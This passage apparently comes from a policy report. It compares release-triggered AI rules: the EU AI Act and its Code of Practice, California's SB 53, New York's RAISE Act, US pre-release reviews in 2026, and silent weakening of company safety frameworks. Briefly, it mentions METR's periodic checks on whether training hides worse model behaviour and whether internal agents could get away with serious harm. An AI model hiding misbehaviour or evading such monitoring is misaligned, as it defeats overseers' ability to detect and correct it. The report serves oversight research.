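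A test of one model in the week before its launch could have produced little of this evidence. A researcher can't learn a company's monitoring systems in three working days, and the incidents involved several models over a long period. Periodic assessment also covers models that never reach the public, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. For risks from misaligned models, METR considers periodic assessment much more promising than assessing a single model at its release.

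It suits other risks less well. A customer could use a model to build a weapon or attack a hospital as soon as they get access, so someone still has to test the model and its safeguards at that point. The companies also took part voluntarily, and neither xAI nor any Chinese laboratory did so.

Periodic reports can go out of date too. By the time METR published its findings on 19 May 2026, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, both since the end of March. The delay matters less than it would for a test of a released model, because METR had studied internal models that were ahead of the public ones. But METR ran its second exercise from August to October, six months after the first, which is long enough for about three main releases at OpenAI's pace. METR has proposed that companies work with it on three recurring questions: whether training might be hiding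 worse behaviour, whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the development of the next model. Evaluators could also use the answer to the last question to estimate how much time they will have.

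## Rules and reviews triggered by a release

METR now assesses companies at intervals, but most legal duties still concern a particular model and fall due when its developer releases it. Most new models are point releases, so a rule that covers only whole-number versions achieves little. Rules triggered by a release can also miss a company's internal use of a model before that release.

| Rule | What sets it off | Time allowed | Point releases | Internal use |
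|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | over 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute; then release in the EU | notice within two weeks; assessment and report by release | count if they materially change the risk | notice and lighter tests during development |
| California's SB 53 | release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | report by release | count if substantial | regular risk summaries to the state |
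| US access process of 2026 | planned release of a leading model | up to 30 days before release | GPT-5.6 counted | no published duty |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate other models too.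 The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer also has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model reaches the threshold or the developer expects it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

A point release does not count as a new model under these guidelines. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, everything a developer builds on one large pretraining run is part of the same model, whether the work happens before or after release. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 would therefore count as one model, although the catalogues list them separately. Another company that adapts a model becomes the developer of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original compute.

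This would leave a large gap if a developer's duties ended with the first release, but the Code of Practice mostly closes it. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while Meta declined to sign.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to complete a full risk assessment before it first releases a model, and another before it releases any deliberate change that materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Further post-training, new tools or more compute for each answer can have this effect. Whether an update needs a new assessment depends on how much it changes the risk, whatever its version number, though the company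 makes the first judgement.

The company must give its report to the Commission's AI Office by release day. The office can allow up to 15 more business days, or three weeks, if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim report. GPT-5.4 came out 28 days after GPT-5.3-Codex, so the full report on one model could arrive only a week before the next model's release. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

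Companies must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. This deadline will rarely matter for a company that releases models as often as OpenAI does, because it will usually have assessed a successor by then.

The Code has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and doesn't require outside evaluators for it. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would make the new model more dangerous. The earlier model must have gone through the full process, unless it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. A company therefore can't approve a long series of small increases in risk by comparing each model only with the one before. Because small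 differences between scores are hard to measure, the Code calls for a wide safety margin.

The rules require less for internal use. Companies must run lighter tests during development, at points they set in advance by time, compute or stage of training. But the full assessment and the report are due only when a version goes on the market, so a cancelled version such as GPT-6.1 Astra would not have needed them. Companies must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, the week when OpenAI didn't know about it would not have counted.

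The AI Office can demand information and access to a model, order a company to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with companies as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers to be used only when discussions are not enough.

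The nine experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter doubted that the compute threshold would last. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they expected the duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies but warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold and also consider measures of capability. They also supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. A small office may struggle to read reports on every major update from every large developer before the next ones arrive.

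### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so repeated post-training can make a model subject to the law. Developers must publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they release it. The law sets no minimum testing period.

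SB 53's rules on internal use go further than those in the EU's Code. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months, even if they release nothing.

The penalties are much smaller than the EU's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and notes that it is legally unclear when a company has violated its own framework. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's 3% would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times as much.

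New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), both laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

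### Washington's reviews in 2026

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but the government intervened in several releases in 2026. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create any licensing requirement.

On 9 June Anthropic released its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw them by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not restore the models until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 approved organisations.

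A Lawfare article of October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is licensing in practice. The argument is persuasive because a company that has seen the government take a rival's models off the market has good reason to seek approval first, whatever the order calls the process. The evidence is still limited, mainly to one forced withdrawal and one restricted launch.

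The arrangement is in one respect worse than a licensing law, which would normally specify what a company must show, how long a decision can take and how to appeal. *The Information* reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the government treats companies alike or know what it looks for in a model.

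The government says the process is voluntary, and companies have mostly cooperated. Google took part before releasing Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI gave the government early access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities. Anthropic has sought tighter limits on the government's power. It circulated a bill in Congress that would let officials block a model only if they showed a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic would rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws.

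Thirty days is a long review at the current pace of releases. To allow a 30-day review of GPT-5.4, OpenAI would have had to hand over the model two days before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Either the government would have received an unfinished version, or OpenAI would have had to delay the release.

By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

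- **FRONTIER Act:** sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act:** requires approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would be licensing in law as well as in practice.
- **SAFE AI Act:** places government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

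The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to covering internal use, because its evaluators would not have to wait for a release. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If OpenAI kept to an average of 57 days between main releases, it would release nine more models in that time.

### Company frameworks and their silent changes

California's law and the EU's Code both require companies to have safety frameworks, but let each company decide much of what goes in its framework. How often a company must test its models therefore depends largely on what it has promised.

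Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, one of which was how precisely a company specifies how often it will run tests. Anthropic scored 100% because it set intervals in both time and compute. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less. All 12 scored zero on another criterion, a promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

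These scores measure what companies had written down by December 2025. A company may test every release without having promised to, or fail to do what it promised. Anthropic earned its perfect score before it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Such rewrites are hard to follow. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. For each material change, Zhu checked whether a reader would learn of it from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement.

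Companies had published an account of the changes for eight of the 12 pairs. These accounts did not identify 252 (64%) of the 392 material changes in those eight pairs. On a more lenient count, which accepts a mention of the general type of commitment, 118 changes (30%) were still missing. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. Companies failed to identify 70% of such changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. Google, for example, had a threshold for AI progress "substantially accelerating", such as to twice the earlier rate. It later removed the mention of doubling, and when it announced that revision, it said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

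Language models did much of the coding under Zhu's direction, and no second person checked it independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64% is less certain than it looks. Other models that recoded a sample got slightly lower rates but found the same tendency towards weakening. Zhu also cautions that omitting a change from a changelog is not evidence of intent, since the people who write it may describe only the changes they care about.

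Without a list of the changes to a company's safety framework, it is hard to tell whether a new model passed because it was safe enough or because the company had relaxed the test. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a materially changed framework and a justification within 30 days, and the EU's Code requires a changelog saying how and why the framework changed. A company can meet both duties with a general description. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and say whether it makes the framework stricter or looser, which seems a modest request. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, would also work. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for its largest, version 3.0.

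### A threshold that frequent releases defeat

The wording of a threshold can also make it useless when releases are frequent. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement includes progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anterola and colleagues turned this into a rule that outsiders could check. If C is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and t is its release date, the rate of improvement from the company's previous best model is

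r = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁) / (tₙ − tₙ₋₁)

In the basic version of the rule, a company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times its earlier normal rate and the two models came out at least three months apart. OpenAI has recently released models 28 to 77 days apart, and at that pace it could not cross the threshold even if progress became a hundred times faster.

Anterola and colleagues fix the rule by comparing the new model with the most recent model that is at least three months older. GPT-6.2 would then be compared with GPT-5.6, released 131 days earlier, instead of with GPT-6 Astra, released 75 days earlier.

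They apply the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. They base the normal rate on the gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 161.

| Earlier model | Score | Days before Mythos Preview | Points gained | Points per year | Multiple of normal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
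| Claude Opus 4.6 | 152 | 61 | 9 | 53.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 145 | 134 | 16 | 43.6 | 2.7 |

The basic rule can't give a positive result for Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.6 is only 61 days older. The repaired rule uses Opus 4.5 and gives a multiple of 2.7, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. It would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

The choice of multiple matters because Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the rate, which 2.7 exceeds. But the policy also requires that AI automation plausibly caused much of the increase. Scores alone can't show this, because extra computing power or more staff could have the same effect.

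The repaired rule also reacts late because it compares over a longer period, which includes older, slower progress and so lowers the multiple from 3.3 to 2.7. The dates when training ended are often private, so the rule may have to use release dates, and a company could then lower its measured rate by holding a model back. Anterola and colleagues suggest outside audits to deal with this, for which auditors would need access to models before release.
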